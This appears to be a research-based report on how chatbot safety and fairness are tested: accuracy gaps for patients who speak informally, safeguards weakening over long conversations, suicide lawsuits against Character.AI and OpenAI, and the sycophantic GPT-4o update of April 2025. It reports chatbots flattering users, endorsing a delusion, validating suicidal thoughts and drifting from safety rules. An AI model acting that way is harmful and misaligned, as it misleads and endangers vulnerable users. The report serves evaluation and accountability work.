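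*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) reported early evidence that the quality of a model's answers depends on who is asking. Three leading models of the time were less accurate and less truthful for users with weaker English, less education or an origin outside the United States.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) tested the effect of the patient's voice directly. They took 1,000 cases from American medical exams and had a language model retell each one in three ways: as a clinician would, as a patient preoccupied with money and work, and as a patient who talks about family and tradition and describes symptoms in metaphors. An automated check confirmed that every original fact was still there, and three physicians who read 300 of the retellings found none missing. Twelve open models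 then answered the same multiple-choice questions about each version. All twelve did worse on both patient versions than on the clinical one, and their average accuracy fell from 63.5% to 54.6% for the patient preoccupied with money and work and to 53.1% for the patient who spoke in metaphors.

In one case, a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, has no hallucinations. When the clinical version stated this plainly, 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the version where the patient uses metaphors and denies seeing "phantoms or spirits", 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations.

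The patients' accounts also differed from the clinical ones in ways other than style. They were more than twice as long, often added details, and were written by a model set to produce more random output. The researchers found that neither length nor added detail explained the gap. In 84 cases the account of money worries happened to include the entire original text, and the models still did 6.8 points worse on these accounts than on the clinical versions. But Singh and colleagues did not generate a neutral version with the same random setting, so they cannot attribute the whole gap to voice.

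Instructing the models to ignore how the patient spoke narrowed the gap by 14%, but only by making answers to the clinical version worse. A tester who looked only at the gap would have counted this as progress. Having each model first rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary roughly halved the gap and improved answers to the patients. However, 34% of the rewritten patient accounts included a numerical age that the patient had not stated, typically wrong by eight years.

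### Would a doctor do better?

A confusing account makes diagnosis harder for people too, so some of the gap might be unavoidable, like the gap caused by coughs. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, therefore compared models with physicians. They used a language model to rewrite medical cases and patients' questions, swapping or removing the patient's gender, or making the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Five models and ten physicians decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see a doctor in person, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original.

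GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, was right 91.7% of the time on the originals, and the physicians were right 90.5% of the time. When the patient's language became more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. Changes in tone lowered its accuracy more than changes in gender did.

Because a rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. Averaged over the four kinds of rewrite, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 13 for Qwen2.5, but only 1.3 for MedGemma, a medical model. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, partly because this analysis excluded the cases in which their majority decision changed.

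Education has a similar effect when a model has to ask the questions itself. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) had fifteen models interview simulated patients. Each patient had a fixed set of medical facts but could speak as someone with more or less education or fluency in English. Diagnoses were 7 to 8 points more accurate for the most educated version of a patient than for the least educated. Better questions might recover some of this loss. On 60 difficult cases, three resident physicians averaged 48%, while five of the models averaged 27% and needed more questions. The patients were language models, with all the faults of simulated users.

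Plain wording alone may do little harm. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) found that rewriting health questions in everyday language lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points on average, while adding a false health claim lowered it by 7.2. The larger losses in the other studies may come more from emotion, metaphor and extra detail than from a lack of medical vocabulary.

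Most of these tests use invented patients, but Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real people's words. They took 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had described their age, sex, ethnicity and other traits. After each conversation, they gave the model the same set of questions, always in the same wording. The 102 medical questions were about whether to seek help for a symptom, and a doctor had checked that the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

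Llama 3, an open model from Meta, answered Black and white users differently on just under half of the medical questions. At the study's 5% significance level, chance alone would produce about five such differences. But the researchers had picked questions on which the model was unsure, and a statistically significant difference can be very small. The earlier conversations also differed in subject, and some users may have stated their identity, so style may not explain the effect.

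Not all the differences favoured white users. Llama 3 and Qwen3, the other model tested, tended to advise Black, Hispanic and Asian users to seek medical help more often than white users, and older users less often than younger ones. More advice to see a doctor can be better care or an unnecessary expense, depending on the symptom, and counting the differing answers does not show which.

These studies used open models or older commercial ones, so their figures do not describe the leading chatbots of late 2026. A developer can run the same tests on a new model before release.

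### What a result by group has to state

It was defensible to describe the hospital software as "equally accurate for Black and white patients," but a hospital could learn almost nothing from that description about which patients the software would leave out. A usable description would state what the software predicted: "Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same in the following year; we have not compared how sick they were." A hospital administrator could see the problem in that sentence without any statistics.

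Testers also have to describe the population when they report a result, including how people got into the data and who is likely to be missing. For a language model, this includes who wrote the questions and in what style. If the developer adjusts for differences between groups, it should also publish the unadjusted scores and state what it held constant and why. In the cough example, the tester would state the assumption that a cough means the same risk of infection in both groups, and a doctor who knew the smaller group could then say whether that was true.

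## What short tests miss in long conversations with vulnerable users

In many chatbot safety tests, the tester sends one dangerous request, grades the reply and starts the next case in an empty conversation. But a lonely or suicidal person may talk to a chatbot for hours a day and reveal a crisis only after weeks. Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND, who led a study of how chatbots answer questions about suicide, told Fortune (2025) that conversations that start out harmless "can evolve in various directions". A multi-turn test, which grades a whole conversation, comes closer to how these people use chatbots.

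Single-question tests remain common. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes a safety benchmark for chatbots. It says the benchmark's limitations include its use of artificial single prompts and its lack of sustained interactions.

### Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives an example: ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but might break the company's own rules after many messages over a long period.

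The company did not explain the cause, but part of it is probably that a language model bases each reply on all the text it receives, including the conversation so far. In a single-question test, that text is little more than the developer's instructions and the question. After 300 messages, it also includes hundreds of earlier statements by the user and replies by the model, and models tend to continue in the tone these set.

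Long use also gives a chatbot more chances to fail. Let pₜ be the chance that reply number t is dangerous, given that no earlier reply was. The chance of at least one dangerous reply in a conversation with n replies is then

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Suppose a suicidal user receives 200 replies, and each has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. The chance of at least one dangerous reply is 18%. If the risk is 0.1% for only the first 20 replies and 1% for the rest, that chance rises to 84%. A single-question test measures only the risk in the first reply, so the chatbot would score 99.9% in both cases.

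### Risk spread over many messages

Sometimes no single message is alarming. A user's request for help with a letter to their parents is harmless in nearly all conversations, but it can be a warning sign if the user has spent the past week describing hopelessness.

Suppose one user in 1,000 is at risk, and that a certain kind of ambiguous message is three times as likely to come from someone at risk as from anyone else. One such message raises the probability that its writer is at risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, which is far too low to justify a response. But the evidence from k messages multiplies:

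odds after k messages = odds before × 3ᵏ.

After six such messages the probability is 42%, and after eight it is 87%. These figures assume that every message adds new evidence, which would be wrong for a novelist who asks eight questions about the same unhappy character. A system that judges each message alone never gets beyond 0.3%. One that considers the whole conversation does better, but it has to start again if the user opens a new chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases where one chat contains subtle signs of danger and a later one contains a request that seems harmless without them.

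ChatGPT's memory feature saves details about the user and supplies them to the model in later conversations so that it can tailor its replies, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers. A tester with a new account sees the replies a new user would get, which may differ from those someone gets after six months of confiding in the chatbot.

### The Setzer and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters and companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleges that he became emotionally dependent on the chatbots, that they engaged him in sexualised conversations, and that the company offered a dangerous product to children. Her claims include product liability, negligence and wrongful death (*In early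 ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, 2025).

The defendants argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. Character.AI's two co-founders and Google also remained in the case, according to Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs.

The case will probably end without a verdict. According to *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026), news broke in January 2026 that Character.AI, its co-founders and Google were likely to settle this suit and several others. Character.AI and the plaintiffs' law firm issued a joint statement praising the company's steps on teen safety. Calvert points out that settlements would leave the main legal questions open, including whether a chatbot's maker can be held responsible for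 a suicide that may have had many causes.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT from September 2024 until he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, on the day the company published its statement about long conversations. In *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), they allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information he used to end his life. They also allege that the memory feature, which was on by default, helped keep him engaged by drawing on what he had told it about himself.

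According to his parents, OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They say the flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They allege that the company never stopped a conversation, although its software could detect a worsening pattern across whole chats. They also allege that the last photograph he sent scored 0% for self-harm risk, although months of earlier messages made its meaning clear.

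OpenAI denies responsibility. In its answer to the court, it disputes what caused his death and points to problems he had before he used ChatGPT. It also argues that he misused ChatGPT by asking for advice about self-harm, which its terms prohibit, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The company says ChatGPT repeatedly refused to answer his questions about self-harm and directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources or people he trusted. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that his parents quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context.

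The two sides' accounts of what ChatGPT wrote are partly compatible, because a long conversation can contain both 100 correct referrals and five dangerous replies. That conversation would score about 95% on a test that graded each reply separately, but it would fail a test of whether the whole conversation was safe.

### Where the suits against OpenAI stand

The Raine case is one of 12 California suits that a San Francisco judge coordinated in February 2026 so that one court could manage them together (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the coordination, and Adam Raine's father opposed it. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that the number of suits could reach 50 or more.

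By December 2026 the group included 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that it is a product and that design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are defects. Several states have also sued OpenAI separately (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

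One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, months after OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). He also alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. Before this suit, OpenAI had asked people in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) to reserve judgment on such cases because first filings often leave out important circumstances. If the father is right, some of the harm came from replies that contained no forbidden content, and a test for such content alone would have passed them.

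### How GPT-4o scored 100% and 73.5%

Adam Raine's parents base part of their case on two test scores for GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT when he used it. OpenAI had long published results from a standard test of whether its models produce forbidden content, and by the time of its *o1 System Card* (2024), GPT-4o's score was close to perfect. A test with scores that high can still show that a new model has become worse, but not where a model needs to improve.

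In the system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing the standard test and instead use a harder one made up of realistic conversations with many turns. According to Adam Raine's parents, the card gives GPT-4o a score of 100% on the old test's prompts about self-harm instructions and 73.5% on the corresponding part of the new one. They conclude that OpenAI had tested the model's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts".

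That conclusion goes too far, because OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes four rounds of testing by outside red teams, and the second round already included multi-turn conversations. The parents' point about the published scores is stronger, since a reader who saw only the 100% score would not have known how the model behaved later in a conversation.

The 26.5-point drop also doesn't measure the effect of length alone, because OpenAI deliberately made the new test harder and expected lower scores. To isolate length, a tester would have to make the same request at the start of one conversation and at the end of a long one, then compare the replies. With 300 such pairs, a tester could see whether the failure rate rises in long conversations, and after roughly how many messages.

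### OpenAI's tests since October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI published results for an updated version of GPT-5. It had tested the new version and the August version on more than 1,000 hard conversations in each of three areas: mental health emergencies such as psychosis and mania; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, which means attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or duties. OpenAI also estimated the change in real use, and asked clinicians to compare the new version's replies with those of GPT-4o. The table gives the results, and its third row is calculated from the first two.

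| | Mental health emergencies | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good replies on hard test, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good replies on hard test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Reduction in bad replies on hard test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated reduction in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Reduction compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

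The test conversations are deliberately hard, so these scores do not measure how often the models fail in everyday use. The scores may also exaggerate the improvement, because if the company picked conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, those models were bound to score poorly. The estimates from real use avoid this problem, but they depend on finding rare conversations among a vast number of ordinary ones.

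The clinicians found smaller improvements, though over an older model. They also disagreed with each other fairly often. Two clinicians reached the same verdict on whether a reply was acceptable 71 to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which statisticians remove with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If clinicians accept half of all replies, two of them would agree 50% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 74% gives a κ of 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If they accept 80%, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and κ falls to 0.19. The 92% score therefore measures how well replies match OpenAI's written definition of a good reply, which many clinicians would dispute in particular cases.

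OpenAI's regular tests already covered suicide and self-harm, but it added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its baseline tests for new models only in October 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT's public release. The August version's scores of 27% and 50% come from tests that OpenAI created after that version launched.

Later releases show why developers have to repeat these tests. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, it reported a mental health score of 88%, down from 94% for the October version of GPT-5. The version of GPT-5.1 that reasons at length before it answers scored 68%. Self-harm scores have not risen steadily either. In its report on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI gives 84% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 94% for GPT-5.2, and 88% for both GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5. It ran these tests without the separate filters used in the finished product, so real users may have seen fewer bad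 replies.

Scores from different reports are hard to compare because OpenAI keeps changing the tests. The August version of GPT-5 scored 51% on emotional reliance in one report and 69% in the next.

### Simulated conversations and safety summaries

In early 2026, before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI also began testing its models with simulated users who hold extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These conversations develop as they go, and a simulated user can press a point for many turns, when a weakening safeguard would show.

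The test that Bentley and colleagues examined at Spring Health works similarly. Its simulated users often failed to match their profiles, which matters more in long conversations. A simulated teenager who is supposed to hide a crisis for 100 messages may reveal it in the third, and the tester will then have measured the easy case again, in which the user discloses the crisis early.

In May 2026 OpenAI reported on a remedy for risk that is spread over separate chats. A model trained for the purpose writes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Together with new training, the change produced these gains on difficult test conversations:

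| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI describes these figures as improvements in "safe-response performance" but does not give the scores before and after. Since the share of safe replies cannot exceed 100%, it was at most 67% before the change if the 50% means that the share grew by half, and at most 50% if it means 50 percentage points.

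That is far below the reliability of over 95% that OpenAI had reported for long conversations in October 2025. But the simulated conversations in October contained requests for self-harm instructions, which are plainly dangerous, while the May tests used requests whose meaning depended on what the user had written earlier. A model can be good at refusing a plainly dangerous request after 100 messages and still miss one that is dangerous only because of what the user said in those messages.

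The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score suggests that some summaries contained errors, which could affect how ChatGPT treats the user in later chats. In everyday conversations, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

### An outside test of ChatGPT for Teens

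On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it switches on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in the weeks before the launch. Its researchers then repeated the tests with the new protections on, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. They published the results in October in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) and rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

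ChatGPT refused sexual role-play, and it encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before the launch. But it still missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute considered necessary. For prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% after it, according to Geoffrey Fowler's 2026 article for the institute, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

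These before-and-after differences are less certain than the failures. With fewer than about 150 such prompts in each round, a fall from 33% to 23% could easily be due to chance. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and the second round, so the new teen settings might not be responsible for the difference. Whatever the earlier rate was, giving a hotline only 23% of the time is low for prompts that clinicians had marked as needing one.

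The parental alerts depended on the account's history. Testers posing as teenagers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, in conversations of up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. The testers received four alerts on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to become active on a newly linked account, but Fowler said the testers also saw failures well after that period.

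OpenAI has a reason to wait for more evidence before it alerts a parent. Messages with signs of suicidal thoughts are so rare that a system reacting to every hint would send many false alarms, and a parent who receives several may start to ignore them. But a system that needs weeks of history will not help a teenager who opens ChatGPT for the first time during a crisis. Testers need both new and well-used accounts to find this gap. The institute would have concluded that the alerts never worked if it had tested only new accounts, and it might have missed the gap if it had tested only well-used ones.

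Some teenagers never receive the protections. The testers also created accounts with adult birth dates. Over a week, they sent about 1,000 prompts that suggested a young user, on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. Later they repeatedly wrote that they were 13, and ChatGPT's replies took this into account, but OpenAI's age prediction never switched the accounts to the teen version. A real teenager's account might give the system stronger signals over a longer period, but the child uses the adult version until the system switches the account.

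Industry and philanthropy fund the institute, and its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates. It says it keeps full editorial independence. It also campaigns on the issue and has called on OpenAI to stop marketing the teen version and to keep teenagers off ChatGPT for now. Its testers were adults who knew what they were looking for, so their conversations may differ from those of real teenagers. But anyone can easily check the finding about missing alerts by linking two new accounts and repeating the test.

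### What longer tests could have shown before release

A developer can simulate six months of use within minutes, because a model's reply depends on the text it receives, including any saved memories, and hardly at all on how much time has passed. A tester can write or generate a long history, load it into the conversation and ask the next question. The history can include signs of distress in one chat and an ambiguous request in another, as in OpenAI's tests of May 2026.

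The main obstacle is cost, because the model has to take in the conversation so far before every reply. For a conversation with 200 exchanges, that adds up to

1 + 2 + … + 200 = 20,100

exchanges of text, about 100 times as much as for 200 separate questions. Developers can avoid most of the repeated work by storing intermediate results. To support a claim that fewer than 1% of such conversations go wrong, the tester needs 300 varied conversations with no failures, or 60,000 replies. That is a modest number for a company with hundreds of millions of users, though writing 300 realistic histories would take clinicians a good deal of time.

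Such a test would probably have exposed the weakness in GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. By then OpenAI had more than a year of real conversations it could have used to build hard cases, and when it later ran a multi-turn test, the model failed about a quarter of the cases on self-harm instructions. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5. OpenAI ran its new mental health test on the August version within weeks of launch, the model scored 27%, and OpenAI had a much better version by October. It could have tested and improved the model before launch if it had built the test earlier.

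The failure that Sewell Setzer's mother alleges would have taken less effort to find. An adult could have posed as a 14-year-old, much as the institute's testers did with ChatGPT, tried to start a romantic conversation, and recorded what happened. For the test to work, the tester would have had to count romance with a child as a failure.

No simulation can show what months of conversation do to a person. A simulated user does not lose sleep, stop seeing friends or come to believe that only the chatbot understands them. If OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's earlier difficulties is correct, a test would also have needed to represent someone who was already unwell. Developers can study attachment in adult volunteers over several weeks, with clinicians on hand and a rule for stopping the study. That study would be unethical with suicidal children, so some evidence about them will come only from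 monitoring for signs of harm after release.

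## How the decision to release is made

Even a realistic test of long conversations protects users only if a bad result can delay the release. For a launch-blocking test, the developer sets a limit in advance and does not release the system if the result is worse than that limit. For other tests, developers only record the results and compare them with those of earlier versions, so a bad result does not by itself block the release.

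Suppose an update makes a chatbot better at programming, but on a test of conversations with delusional users, the share of replies that endorse the delusion rises from 2% to 6%. If the developer blocks any release that scores above 3%, the update has to wait, even if the programming gains are large. Anyone who wants to release it anyway must argue for a higher limit. If the developer tracks the score but has set no limit, a worried employee has to persuade colleagues that the increase matters more than better programming. If nobody has written a test, the employee has only an impression to weigh against measured gains in programming.

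### What could block a ChatGPT update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company checked a chatbot update. It used fixed test sets to measure skills such as mathematics and programming, along with personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff talked with the model to judge how it behaved, in what they called a "vibe check". The company also ran safety evaluations, and then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test.

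OpenAI says only its safety evaluations can block a launch. These dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. It was extending its tests for deception and invented facts, but used those results more to track progress than to block a launch. The release process had no test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, although OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged it.

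A test built around malicious users can miss the danger to someone in a manic episode who asks whether to spend his savings acting on a revelation, because he means no harm and a reply encouraging him contains nothing forbidden.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, the company's software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

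The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified score with two signals shows how that can happen:

score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user rating.

In an invented example, a user describes a bad business plan. An honest reply might score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, and a flattering reply 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight of 0.2 and the main signal has the rest, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If user ratings have a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Changing the weights can therefore reverse which reply the training favours. OpenAI also thinks that each of its changes looked beneficial alone and that they may have caused the problem only in combination, so testing them one at a time could have missed it.

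The combined update generally looked good in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four said that users preferred the replies of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH's replies were too focused on keeping conversations going and too full of praise, and staff opened a chat channel to discuss the problem.

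In OpenAI's own, milder account, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. The company had to choose between good measurements and subjective doubts, and it launched because of positive signals from users.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts releasing the update |
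| Friday 25 April | It completes the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | It monitors early use and feedback, and by Sunday it sees that the model is not behaving as expected |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | It changes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | It starts a full return to an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
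| Friday 2 May | It publishes its detailed account and calls the launch "the wrong call" |

Many complaints were about absurd flattery, but some were more serious. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user for speaking the truth so clearly. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this could raise safety concerns about mental health.

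### Why the A/B test could not settle the question

The A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on such a test, so the positive result was weak evidence that the replies were good for them.

The test also had little chance of revealing harm to a small group. At the rate OpenAI later estimated, a trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all 70 went from liking the chatbot to disliking it, overall approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points. Some might have rated the new version higher, because a person with a grandiose delusion may enjoy hearing that it is true, and a larger trial would not have fixed that problem.

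Commenting on OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the company's biggest mistake was to let automated tests and A/B results overrule the vibe checks. A former leader of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities places the mistake earlier, arguing in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company had not run the right tests and so did not know that the model was disobeying its goals.

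These criticisms call for different remedies. If Willison is right, testers need more power over the release, but a company that stopped a release over every vague doubt would also hold back helpful updates. As a compromise, OpenAI could have postponed the launch and written a test for what its testers had noticed. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy tests. Running one of these would probably have taken only days.

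### What became of the promised changes

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback, giving more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a longer account, it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, let interested users try some versions early, and publish the known limitations of each update.

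Outsiders have had trouble checking whether OpenAI kept these promises. In July 2025, Georgetown Law found that the company had published only general descriptions of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. It also had not disclosed who approved the April update or what results a model needed before release.

OpenAI appears to have built new tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company decided to speed up its work on sycophancy tests, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI's baseline tests have covered mental health emergencies and emotional reliance since October 2025, but these tests do not necessarily block a launch. The company released GPT-5.1 Instant even though it scored lower on mental health than the previous version. OpenAI may have a fixed minimum score that both versions met.

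In April, OpenAI returned to a version from late March that it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. Going further back would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding, so OpenAI made the March version the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

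Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. The April update was available for less than a week, so it probably explains few of these cases. The list also can't show how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT warned employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was also one of the measures on which HH had done well.

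### Was GPT-4o tested for only a week in 2024?

An older dispute concerns GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024. The families of users who died and three surviving users brought seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. They allege that the company compressed months of safety testing into one week to launch before Google's Gemini, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), one of the organisations representing them. The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* describes inadequate testing as a common claim in the product liability suits against OpenAI. Most of the suits focus on GPT-4o, which the company retired in February 2026.

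The one-week figure was already public. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* (in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal) reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests to meet the May launch date. The article cited three anonymous sources, one of whom said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release.

A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which runs these tests, confirmed that they took place in one week. He said this was enough time to complete them but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She added that OpenAI had tested extensively, both internally and externally, and held back some multimedia features for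 further safety work.

The tests in the *Post*'s article were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and extra weeks of them would not have shown how GPT-4o responded to a lonely teenager. OpenAI had also put GPT-4o through four rounds of outside red teaming. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that one important set of tests took a week, but not the broader claim that OpenAI cut all its safety testing from months to a week. Court cases may bring out internal documents that support the broader claim.

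In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. How much that proves depends on what the tests contained. GPT-4o later did much worse on a test with long, realistic conversations than on the standard one.

The preparedness team had anticipated the tight schedule, so it rehearsed the tests in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities. As a fallback, it agreed with company leaders in April that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. This was sensible, because managers will find it easier to accept a failed test if they still have something to launch. But the team warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little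 time to study the results. An alarming result might have triggered the fallback, but a puzzling one that needed another week of work would have been much harder to act on.

### Which harms companies choose to test for

A developer that sets its own blocking tests chooses which harms can stop a release. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit model developers about how they make these choices. One interviewee from a commercial developer said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

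Another interviewee explained that companies focus on toxic output because it can damage their reputation and corporate risk management already covers it. Bias and unequal performance threaten a company's reputation less. One employee said the company was playing bias down because of the political climate. Others described practical obstacles, including too few researchers and no agreed way to measure many harms. Ten people cannot represent the whole industry, and the researchers received few responses from outside Europe and North America.

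The published record fits what these people said. On Reuel and colleagues' scale, where 3 is the most detailed, developers' average score for reporting on bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, then rose to 1.09 a year later. The 2022 average covers only four models and the 2025 average only eleven, so they depend heavily on which companies released models. On differences in performance between groups, Google's reports averaged 1.33, OpenAI's 1.18 and Anthropic's 0.67.

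A low score doesn't prove that a developer tested little, since a company could require a model to pass a strict bias test before release and publish nothing about it. The outside evaluations in the study were far more detailed, but they appeared after release.

### How Amsterdam tested Smart Check

In 2023, Amsterdam stopped Smart Check because of its test results for different groups. The model was meant to select which welfare applications investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people at home, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of their cases.

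Amsterdam had reason to be careful, because over six years the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, of childcare benefit fraud. The national government, which had used an algorithm to build risk profiles, resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam hoped that a better model would reduce needless investigations and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an investigation by three news organisations.

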